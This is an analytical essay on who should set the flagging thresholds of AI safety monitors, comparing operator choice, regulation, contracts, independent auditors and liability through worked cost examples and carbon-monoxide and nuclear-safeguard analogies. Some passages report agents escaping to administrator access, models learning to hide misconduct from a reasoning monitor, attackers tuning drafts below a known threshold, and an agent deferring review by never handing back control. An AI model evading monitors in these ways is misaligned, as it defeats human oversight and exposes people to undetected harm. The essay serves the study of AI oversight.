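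The September escape also happened in the workload that OpenAI watches most closely. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep the company from running round-the-clock alerts everywhere. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. Other workloads send alerts during working hours, and internal Codex traffic sends none. The July attack began in an evaluation, not a training run, so if a similar escape began on a Friday evening, an alert could wait until Monday morning. That delay would be more than 60 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay.

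An automatic pause would remove much of that risk. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically, and according to Diario TI, OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until every workload has an automatic pause, the burden of proof shifts only when someone is on duty to receive the alert.

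### Retuning in days

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that access ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop, and that if Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. An outside body that had to approve each of these changes would probably have delayed some of them.

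Thresholds need frequent retuning, even in routine operation. A new reviewer model scores the same activity differently, so the false-positive rate changes if the cutoff stays the same. OpenAI, for example, has replaced the GPT-5.4 reviewer it used in March. A change in the AI being monitored may also affect the scores. An operator can reset the cutoff with the formula from Schirmer and colleagues as soon as it has collected enough fresh harmless traffic. A regulator that had written the old cutoff into a rule would have to amend the rule. This argument is much weaker against a rule that sets a required result, such as a detection rate, and leaves the tuning to the operator.

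An operator can loosen a threshold as fast as it can tighten one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a "continuous calibration of risks and benefits", and OpenAI would receive many of those benefits. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But the word "may" leaves unclear which decisions they review, and both bodies belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

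David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If he is right, OpenAI's ability to tighten its monitors in 11 days is less reassuring than it looks. But his remedy goes beyond handing the decision to a regulator, because he wants people to look past specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies. A company with a poor safety culture could obey a fixed threshold while neglecting coverage or escalation.

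### Keeping the settings secret

An attacker who has a copy of the monitor and knows the threshold can test drafts in private and send only those that score below it. Without knowing the threshold, the attacker has to experiment on the live system. At a threshold of 3.04 in the earlier example, each harmful attempt has a 48% chance of raising a flag, so three independent attempts have an 86% chance of raising at least one. If a flag leads to the loss of an account, the attacker would probably lose accounts while trying to find a secret threshold.

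A monitored model can also learn to evade the monitor. If OpenAI reduced a model's reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning, training could teach the model to hide its misconduct, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged sample in training. This keeps the threshold from shaping the model, but the people who run the monitor must coordinate closely with those who run the training, which an operator can arrange more easily than an outsider.

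Some settings don't need to be secret. An agent that knows OpenAI reviews a random 5% of unflagged activity still can't tell which steps will be reviewed. If it takes 20 harmful steps that the probes miss, and OpenAI samples each step independently, the reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI has published the sampling rate, the order of the layers and the hours at which alerts reach staff. An overall detection rate seems unlikely to help an attacker more than the news that alerts on Codex traffic are switched off.

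Operators can also keep their settings secret from attackers while disclosing them to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality. Secrecy protects bad settings as well as good ones. Outside testers found that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could put off review indefinitely by continuing to work.

### What a false alarm costs customers

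This system mostly monitors OpenAI's own agents, which can do serious damage to the company. In July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, as Diario TI notes. OpenAI therefore has strong reasons of its own to catch them, so internal monitoring is a favourable example for operator control. Monitoring outside customers also involves other people's privacy and money, and victims who have no contract with OpenAI.

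OpenAI uses a different escalation rule for external use. For models above its critical cyber threshold, a version of the monitor checks external use that involves tools, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It also operates under agreements that OpenAI will keep none of a customer's data, although this can leave the monitor with less context.

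These choices reflect knowledge that a regulator would struggle to match. OpenAI knows which customers have promised confidentiality to their own clients and which products break when a conversation stops halfway. A customer's security team can often tell faster than OpenAI whether an agent was supposed to open a file, so sending the alert to that team may make false alarms less burdensome for everybody.

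The same choices favour the people OpenAI hears from. Showing the flag to the user works well when an agent has gone astray and the user wants to stop it, but it does nothing for a victim if the user is directing the attack. The monitor also covers tool requests that customers send through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those sent through its Chat Completions API. A customer who finds the monitor inconvenient can choose Chat Completions, while the people an unmonitored agent might harm have no say in the choice.

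## The case for thresholds fixed by regulators

A regulator can count the losses of future victims of chatbot-assisted fraud, who have no say in how operators set their monitors. In the running example, a regulator that counted both kinds of error in full would make the operator with a 2% share lower its threshold from 3.57 to 2.27. The total daily cost would fall from $3.59 million to $1.74 million, without the bargaining that Coase's solution requires.

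This assumes that the regulator weighs both errors fairly, but agencies have incentives too. If a missed attack makes the news, politicians will ask what the regulator was doing, while few people will blame it for the harmless conversations that strangers read. An agency that bore only a tenth of the cost of false alarms would over-flag, as an operator in that position would, and the total cost would be slightly higher than if it had let the 2% operator set its own threshold.

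### Competition and a common floor

Competition can keep thresholds high even when every operator would prefer them lower. Suppose two operators each have a 2% share and a threshold of 3.57. Lowering the threshold to 2.27 adds $523,000 a day to an operator's costs. Suppose also that scandals damage trust in AI products generally, so that each operator's move to 2.27 is worth $300,000 a day to each of them. If both move, each gains $600,000 and pays $523,000, for a net gain of $77,000 a day. But an operator that moves alone loses $223,000 a day, while its rival gains $300,000. Each does better at 3.57 whatever the other does, so both stay there.

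A binding rule would move both operators to a threshold of 2.27 and leave both richer. A private promise would be much less reliable, because neither operator can see the other's threshold and either could gain $223,000 a day by secretly returning to its old one. The $300,000 figure for the shared benefit is invented. If the benefit were under about $262,000, the operators would oppose the rule, even though the public would still gain from it.

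A legal minimum stops developers from undercutting each other only if it covers all the competitors. The California, New York and Illinois AI statutes apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

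Legislators have argued for uniform reporting, though not for uniform thresholds. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that some developers' voluntary reporting is too inconsistent to protect the public. The legislature concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". The New York State Senate (2026) used almost the same words in its bill amending the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. The same argument gives some reason to standardize detection rates, since the public learns little from a report that a monitor "works well" unless "well" means the same thing at every company.

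California had considered a stronger law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harms from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### What current law requires of monitors

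The thresholds set by current statutes determine which models and companies the law covers. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They also require those developers to describe how they define "thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a weapon. These capability thresholds are unrelated to the score at which a monitor flags a conversation.

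California requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A company could meet this requirement with a careful account of its monitor's detection rate or with a paragraph of generalities. New York's law requires developers to cover the same topics "in detail", and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

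Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three laws that requires independent yearly audits, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and therefore with its own framework. The auditor can test whether the monitor meets a stated detection rate, such as catching 90% of planted test cases, only if the company committed to one in its framework.

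Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could spread widely. Their providers must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The article does not set a numerical flagging threshold or false-positive budget for monitors.

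The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies one way to comply with the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Signing is voluntary, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Under the chapter's first commitment, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, signatories agree to write, implement and update a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable". Each company still decides whether to define "acceptable" as a detection rate, and what that rate should be.

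The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of a threshold. The director uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention the settings of the developers' monitors.

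| Legal text | Flagging threshold, detection rate or audit rate it fixes | What it requires of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | None in its framework commitment | Signatories write and follow their own framework |
| California SB 53 | None | Write, publish and follow its own framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
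| New York RAISE Act | None | Write, publish and follow its own framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Write, publish and follow its own framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | None (it provides for a capability threshold for models) | Nothing compulsory |

The state laws may even discourage companies from committing to a number. New York law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises a 90% detection rate takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

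The incident-reporting rules have a similar weakness, because a developer that sets a high threshold discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after they discover it, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe one occurred.

Most of the harm in the running example would also fall outside these state laws. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ten undetected frauds a day at $500,000 each would add up to about $1.8 billion a year without meeting that definition.

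A numerical threshold could still be set without a new statute. Article 55 lets companies rely on codes of practice only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that could include a detection test. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could probably require companies to report a detection rate, but it is much less clear whether it could also set a minimum.

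### Carbon monoxide alarms

Public standards for other detectors do fix sensitivity. Home carbon monoxide alarms in the United States have one called UL 2034, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) first published in 1992. It limits both kinds of error. The alarm maker BRK lists these requirements, with the gas in parts per million (ppm) of air:

| Carbon monoxide level | Must stay silent for | Must sound by |
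|---|---|---|
| 30 ppm | 30 days | Not required |
| 70 ppm | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 150 ppm | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 400 ppm | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |

The limits in the middle column prevent false alarms, and those in the right-hand column prevent misses. A manufacturer can't pass by making the alarm extremely sensitive, because it would then sound too early at 70 ppm, or by making it sluggish, so it needs a sensor good enough to meet both limits. The choice of what to leave out is also public. Under the standard's scope clause, which the American standards institute ANSI publishes, the alarms aren't intended to sound for long-term, low-level exposure.

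The UL 2034 standard helped to create the carbon monoxide detectors it described. In *New Standard For Carbon Monoxide Detectors Can Save Hundreds Of Lives*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recommended that people buy detectors meeting the standard. It added that none were on sale yet, but that it expected them that summer. If regulators set a demanding pair of error limits for AI monitors, companies might likewise build monitors to meet them, though they might also find that no monitor can.

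However, CPSC's *Carbon Monoxide (CO) Alarms* lists UL 2034 as a voluntary standard and names no relevant federal rulemaking. Regulators in many countries recognise UL's standards, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Standards for CO-Detecting Devices* (2025), and public authorities sit on the technical committees with manufacturers, testing laboratories and safety organisations. The precedent is therefore good evidence that a whole industry can work to one published sensitivity, but weaker evidence that a government agency should choose the numbers.

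### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also plans for both missed diversions and false alarms. The commonly cited figures are a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Together these numbers dictate how accurately inspectors must measure. Suppose they compare the plutonium a plant should contain with the amount they find, and their error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms to 5%, they raise an alarm only if the apparent loss exceeds 1.645σ. To catch a real loss of 8 kilograms 90% of the time, that loss must lie at least another 1.282σ above the alarm line:

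8 kg ≥ 1.645σ + 1.282σ, so σ ≤ 2.7 kg.

If the measurements are any less accurate, no threshold meets both goals. By fixing both error rates, the agency forces an improvement in the detector, which a rule about the threshold alone could not do.

The monitor in the running example would pass the same test. At a threshold of 1.645, it catches 91% of harmful interactions and flags 5% of harmless ones. But a plant that made one such comparison a month would have a false alarm about every 20 months, while the monitor would raise 50,000 a day. A regulator that applied the IAEA's percentages to a chatbot would therefore get far more false alarms than the IAEA would get from a plant.

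The IAEA also applies these goals to its own inspections. It sets its detector's sensitivity and pays the inspectors who follow up an alarm, which is simpler than setting the threshold of a private company's monitor.

### Why these standards work

Carbon monoxide and plutonium are measured in physical units, so seventy parts per million of carbon monoxide is the same concentration in any house or laboratory. A monitor's score of 3.04, however, means nothing on another company's monitor, or even on the same company's monitor after an update.

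Carbon monoxide alarms and nuclear safeguards also deal with more stable threats than an AI monitor does. The chemistry of carbon monoxide doesn't change in response to new alarms. A state hiding plutonium can adapt, and the IAEA has to expect that, but the state can't change the mass of the plutonium, which is what the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold is based on. A fraudster, by contrast, can rephrase a request to an AI model until it looks like ordinary customer service.

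Finally, testers can repeat the tests. The International Code Council's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study* describes exposing alarms to 70, 150 and 400 ppm in March 1999 and in eleven further scheduled rounds ending in March 2004, with a separate false-alarm test at 30 ppm. Every round could use the same three concentrations, so the testers could tell whether an alarm had deteriorated. Planted test cases are the nearest equivalent for an AI monitor, but they become less useful over time because models learn to recognise them and a company can tune its monitor to cases it has seen.

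These differences rule out a universal score cutoff. A rule could more plausibly specify how a monitor must perform on test cases that a public body keeps secret and regularly replaces. UL 2034 already works somewhat like this, since it specifies how the finished alarm must respond to gas, not which sensor reading triggers it.

### Slow revision

UL began work on its standard for carbon monoxide alarms in 1989 and published it in 1992. It revised the standard in 1995, because of concerns about the alarms' stability, and again in 1998, according to the International Code Council's *UL 2034 Short History* (2005). The rule that alarms must ignore 30 ppm for 30 days took effect in October 1998, six years after the first version. By comparison, OpenAI took 11 days to extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

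Fixed numbers in AI law are already becoming outdated. Crowell & Moring report that only a few models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A definition meant for the most advanced models could soon cover many ordinary ones.

Requiring a detection rate instead of a score doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose the rule requires a detection rate of 77%, and attackers then rephrase their requests as in the earlier example, lowering the average harmful score from 3 to 2. To keep catching 77%, the operator must lower its threshold from 2.27 to 1.27. False alarms rise from 11,600 to about 102,000 a day. The total cost reaches $6.3 million, compared with $5 million with no monitor at all, so compliance would do more harm than good until the regulator revised its number.

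Lawmakers have tried to make their numbers easier to change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature still has to act on them. The executive order avoids that delay by leaving the capability threshold to the NSA director. A monitor rule could also leave its threshold to an official, or it could follow UL 2034 and cap false alarms as well. In the rephrasing example, an operator facing both limits couldn't meet them, and would have to ask the regulator for relief before flagging 102,000 harmless interactions a day.

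### Numbers that help evaders

Publishing a score cutoff would help an attacker who had a copy of the monitor, but a regulator doesn't need to publish everything it sets. The executive order keeps its capability tests classified, and Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises.

A better answer may be to publish the goal and randomise the checks, as in nuclear inspections. Suppose a plant stores plutonium in 400 containers of 2 kilograms each, so a thief has to empty four to get 8 kilograms. Inspectors who open 175 containers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one that is empty. A thief who knows both numbers and the formula behind them still doesn't know which containers the inspectors will open.

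Random review of AI traffic works the same way, except that the operator has no complete list of what ought to be there. An inspector who finds an empty container knows something is wrong, so the reviewer's task is harder because each conversation has to be judged. Secrecy also has a drawback here, because nobody outside government can tell whether a classified threshold is too lenient. Critics make much the same complaint about operators.

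### Small firms

A small firm needs about as many test cases as a large one to check its monitor's detection rate. If the true rate is near 77%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 270 planted harmful cases, whether the operator handles ten thousand interactions a day or a billion.

A uniform floor can also be wrong for a firm whose users rarely do harm. Suppose an operator has one harmful interaction in a million rather than ten. Its best threshold is 3.04, where the total cost of errors to everyone is $317,000 a day. A rule requiring it to catch 77% of harmful interactions would lower the threshold to 2.27 and raise that cost to $697,000. Having no monitor would cost $500,000, which is less than the cost of running one that meets the floor.

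The state laws exempt small firms from most duties until their revenue passes $500 million. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might pose a catastrophic risk in future. Revenue is a poor guide to how many dangerous users a company has, and attackers can use a revenue-based exemption to identify companies with fewer duties. A regulator could instead vary the floor with the product's risk, so that a tool able to attack computer networks faced a higher floor than a recipe assistant, regardless of their owners' revenue. This would be fairer, but it would give companies a reason to understate their products' risks.

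### Capture

The companies that a rule restrains usually have more time and money to spend on shaping it than the people it protects. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), President Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. A note by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), also describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of the draft. If companies can soften a voluntary order, they would presumably fight much harder over a compulsory detection rate.

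Industry influence isn't always a sign of capture. UL revised its standard in 1998 partly in response to comments from the gas industry, and the new rules made alarms wait longer before sounding at low levels of gas. That may have prevented some needless call-outs for gas companies and evacuations for households. A committee without manufacturers would also get some facts about their sensors wrong.

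Leaving the threshold to operators gives the industry the whole decision, so it doesn't remove the industry's influence. People can at least examine and dispute a public rule. Anyone who thinks the 1998 change went too far can look up the old requirement, the new one and the date it took effect, whereas an operator that raises its threshold from 2.27 to 3.57 doesn't have to tell anyone.

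## The case for thresholds set by contract or by an independent body

A contract could set a monitor's operating point without a new law and stop the operator from changing it alone. The parties would agree on a detection rate, a false-positive budget, a procedure for revising both, and a remedy if the monitor falls short. They could choose the numbers themselves or adopt those of an independent body they all accept, much as a builder can order carbon monoxide alarms that meet the UL 2034 standard.

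Contracts can change much faster than standards or statutes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its contract with the US Department of Defense on 6 February 2026 and signed another on 27 February. The following week, the two sides clarified the newer agreement's limits on surveillance, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. By comparison, UL took six years to settle its rule on ignoring low levels of gas.

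The customer may also know about misses that the operator never hears about. If a bank uses an AI to serve its account holders, fraud victims will ask the bank for their money back, and the bank can trace their complaints to conversations the monitor did not flag. Suppose the bank has to refund some of these losses, so it bears 48% of the cost of each miss and the operator bears 2%. If the two also bear the full cost of false alarms, the best threshold for them jointly is 2.50, where the monitor catches 69% of harmful cases. The operator alone would choose 3.57, where the monitor catches 28%.

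The bank also would not have to prove that the monitor caused a particular loss. If the contract requires a 77% detection rate and the monitor catches only half of a large set of planted test cases, the operator is in breach, even if nobody has yet found a victim.

### What a threshold clause has to contain

A promise to run "an effective monitor" would give a court or an auditor very little to check. For the running example, a usable clause might contain these terms:

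| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Flag at least 77% of harmful test cases and at most 1.2% of harmless traffic |
| Coverage and escalation | Score all the customer's traffic; a second model reads each flag within five minutes |
| Test set | 270 cases for each type of harm, with a third of them replaced every quarter |
| Holder of the test set | An outside laboratory that shows the cases to neither side in advance |
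| Notice of changes | Tighten at once and report it within a day; loosen only after 30 days' notice and a new test |
| Audit rights | Unannounced tests, and a random sample of unflagged traffic |
| Remedy | A fixed payment for each failed test, and a right to end the contract after two |

The metric needs both numbers, for the same reason that UL 2034 limits both kinds of error.

The parties also need a pass mark below the promised rate, because test results vary by chance. If the pass mark were 77%, a monitor that really catches 77% of harmful cases would fail about half its tests. If it had to catch only 194 of the 270 cases, or 72%, it would fail about 2% of them. A monitor whose true rate had slipped to 67% would still pass about 5% of the time.

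An operator that held the test set could tune its monitor to those cases. A customer that held it could add ambiguous cases to collect the penalty, or leave out harms that it doesn't suffer. An outside laboratory has less reason to do any of this, and it can spread the cost of writing good cases over many contracts.

The duty to give notice has to cover more than changes to the threshold, since switching to a cheaper reviewer model can lower the detection rate just as much. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would require developers to publish a new system card (a public account of a model's tests and risks) if they release a model under "materially weaker safeguards" than a comparable earlier one. A contract could use the same phrase as its trigger for notice and define it, for example, as a drop of ten percentage points in the detection rate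 on the test set.

The penalty has to exceed what the operator saves by breaking its promise. The operator with a 2% share of the miss cost saves $523,000 a day by running its monitor at a threshold of 3.57 instead of 2.27, or about $47 million over 90 days. If the laboratory tests once every 90 days and the contract caps the penalty at $10 million, the operator saves money by breaking the promise and paying the penalty. The tests must also be unannounced, or the operator could lower its threshold just for the day of the test.

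### The people outside the contract

Coase's rancher and farmer could reach a good bargain because the damage affected only the two of them. A bargain between an operator and its customer often affects other people too. Contract theory predicts that two parties who can bargain freely will choose the terms that give them the largest combined gain and divide it through the price. Harm to anyone else doesn't affect the terms unless it exposes the parties to legal liability or damages their reputation.

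A contract can therefore be worse than leaving the threshold to the operator. Suppose a false alarm costs the operator $25 and the customer $25, while the operator pays 2% of the cost of a miss and the customer pays nothing. If the operator sets the threshold alone, it ignores the customer's $25 and chooses 3.34, where the monitor catches 37% of harmful cases. If they negotiate, the customer can offer a higher price for fewer interruptions, and they settle on 3.57, where the monitor catches 28%. The two companies together save about $3,700 a day, but the additional harm to other people is about $406,000 a day.

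Even if the parties signed a strict clause, perhaps to reassure the public, they might not keep to it. A customer that loses nothing from misses has little reason to pay for tests or claim the penalty, and both sides would gain by loosening the clause later. The parties can revise a contract within weeks, which helps when attackers change their methods but also lets them quietly drop a threshold that has become inconvenient.

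One way to reduce this problem is to give an independent body a veto over any loosening of the threshold. Another is to make the penalty payable to a victims' fund that has its own right to sue. An insurer that covered the operator's misses would also have a reason to insist on a lower threshold. But the operator and customer would first have to agree to these terms, and they would be least willing to agree when most of the harm falls on others.

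### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon appears to have asked for a contract term that dealt with only one kind of error. A version of OpenAI's two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

It is unclear whether the clause was ever in force. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A Pentagon spokesperson says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept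 had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said the document wasn't final. The government blacked out the corresponding passage in the 27 February version, so outsiders can't check what replaced the clause. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so its framing calls for some caution. But OpenAI's denial supports the narrower claim that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

The wording concerns refusals by the model, not flags from a monitor, but it would still be a bad template for a threshold clause. It doesn't distinguish between refusing harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, so a supplier could fully comply by refusing nothing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the wording probably meant "little or no safeguards".

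The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a soldier with lawful orders would consider that a false alarm. A contract clause could limit refusals of authorised requests and set a minimum refusal rate for unauthorised ones.

Other Pentagon terms concern the uses a supplier may forbid. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the department wanted the chatbot for "all lawful uses", which would prevent OpenAI from adding its own restrictions. The wording OpenAI has published from its later agreement prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans. Anthropic says its own deal collapsed because the department wouldn't accept contractual bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Such terms help define what counts as a harmful case, but they don't set how many a monitor must catch.

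Ordinary commercial contracts may move closer to that. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts advises companies that buy advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts.

### What independent bodies may do

Two California laws, a White House agreement and a draft federal bill gave outside assessors a role in 2026, but none lets an outsider set or change a monitor's settings.

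An early draft of California's SB 813 came closest to having an independent body set the threshold. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, private bodies would have set requirements for AI models and decertified those that failed to meet them. Such a body could have required a certain detection rate. A later draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, created a state commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard".

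Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations propose their own metrics and methods, and the companies they assess may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But no company has to hire one, and the organization can only examine. Companies have some reason to volunteer, because a court can treat an audit under a recognized standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. An operator and a customer could also name one of these organizations in their contract as the holder of the test set.

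Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before they assess any AI controls that California law requires, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). For each deficiency, the auditor's report must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably fix it. An auditor could therefore recommend a lower threshold but couldn't impose one. The law also forbids auditors to assess a control that they "materially designed" for the company. An outside body that chose an operator's threshold probably couldn't audit it, so a contract might need one body to set the threshold and another to check it.

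President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

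The external auditor assesses whether the company's monitoring and detection systems are working as intended. This is a weak test of a threshold because the company decides what it intends. If an operator deliberately set its monitor at 3.57, the monitor would be working as intended while missing seven in ten harmful cases. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but its members are directors of that company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could adopt a minimum detection rate. But operators would be setting that rate, so it would have the same weakness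 as a contract that leaves out the people harmed by missed cases.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October report by Politico, says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. Anthropic says it based the bill on the *Advanced AI Framework*, which lets evaluators ask about safeguards and requires them to publish any disagreement with the developer's main claims about risk. An evaluator could therefore say publicly that a monitor misses too much.

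It couldn't make the developer lower the threshold, though. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would have to be as large as the catastrophic risks in the state laws and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The frauds in the running example wouldn't qualify here either. The framework had also listed milder remedies, including fines for deploying a model with inadequately mitigated risks, which would suit a badly set threshold better than a suspension.

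The bill could also remove some of the outside scrutiny that states have introduced. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would override state rules on third-party audits, possibly including Illinois's yearly audits. On 5 November, Baker Botts described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

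Any of these arrangements, or a private contract, would need assessors with good tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's own federal proposal for specifying the override of state law far more fully than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the assessing institutions. Until those institutions exist, an operator and a customer who wanted to sign the clause above would have trouble finding a laboratory to hold the test set.

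## The case for making operators pay for missed detections

If operators had to pay for the harm they miss, nobody outside the company would have to choose a threshold or hold a secret test set. In the running example, an operator that bore the full cost of both errors would choose a threshold of 2.27. If attackers rephrased their requests as in the earlier example, it would move to 2.15 without outside direction, at a total cost of about $3.6 million a day, compared with $6.3 million under a rule fixed at 77%.

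### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation controls a risk better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The operator's knowledge of its own traffic is a reason to prefer liability over regulation. Liability is probably also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to inspect operators that have done none. Lawsuits are still expensive, and Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), includes lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the operating cost of the courts among their costs. Liability is also weaker here because a small operator can't pay for a disaster, and fraud victims are unlikely to sue when they seldom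 learn that a chatbot was involved.

Shavell thought that liability suits the typical tort (a civil wrong such as careless driving), and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. An AI monitor looks for both kinds of harm. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers escape suits or lack the money to pay damages.

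Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives liability a larger role. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to three scholars who see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the core problem of AI developers imposing risks on other people.

### Misses that nobody traces

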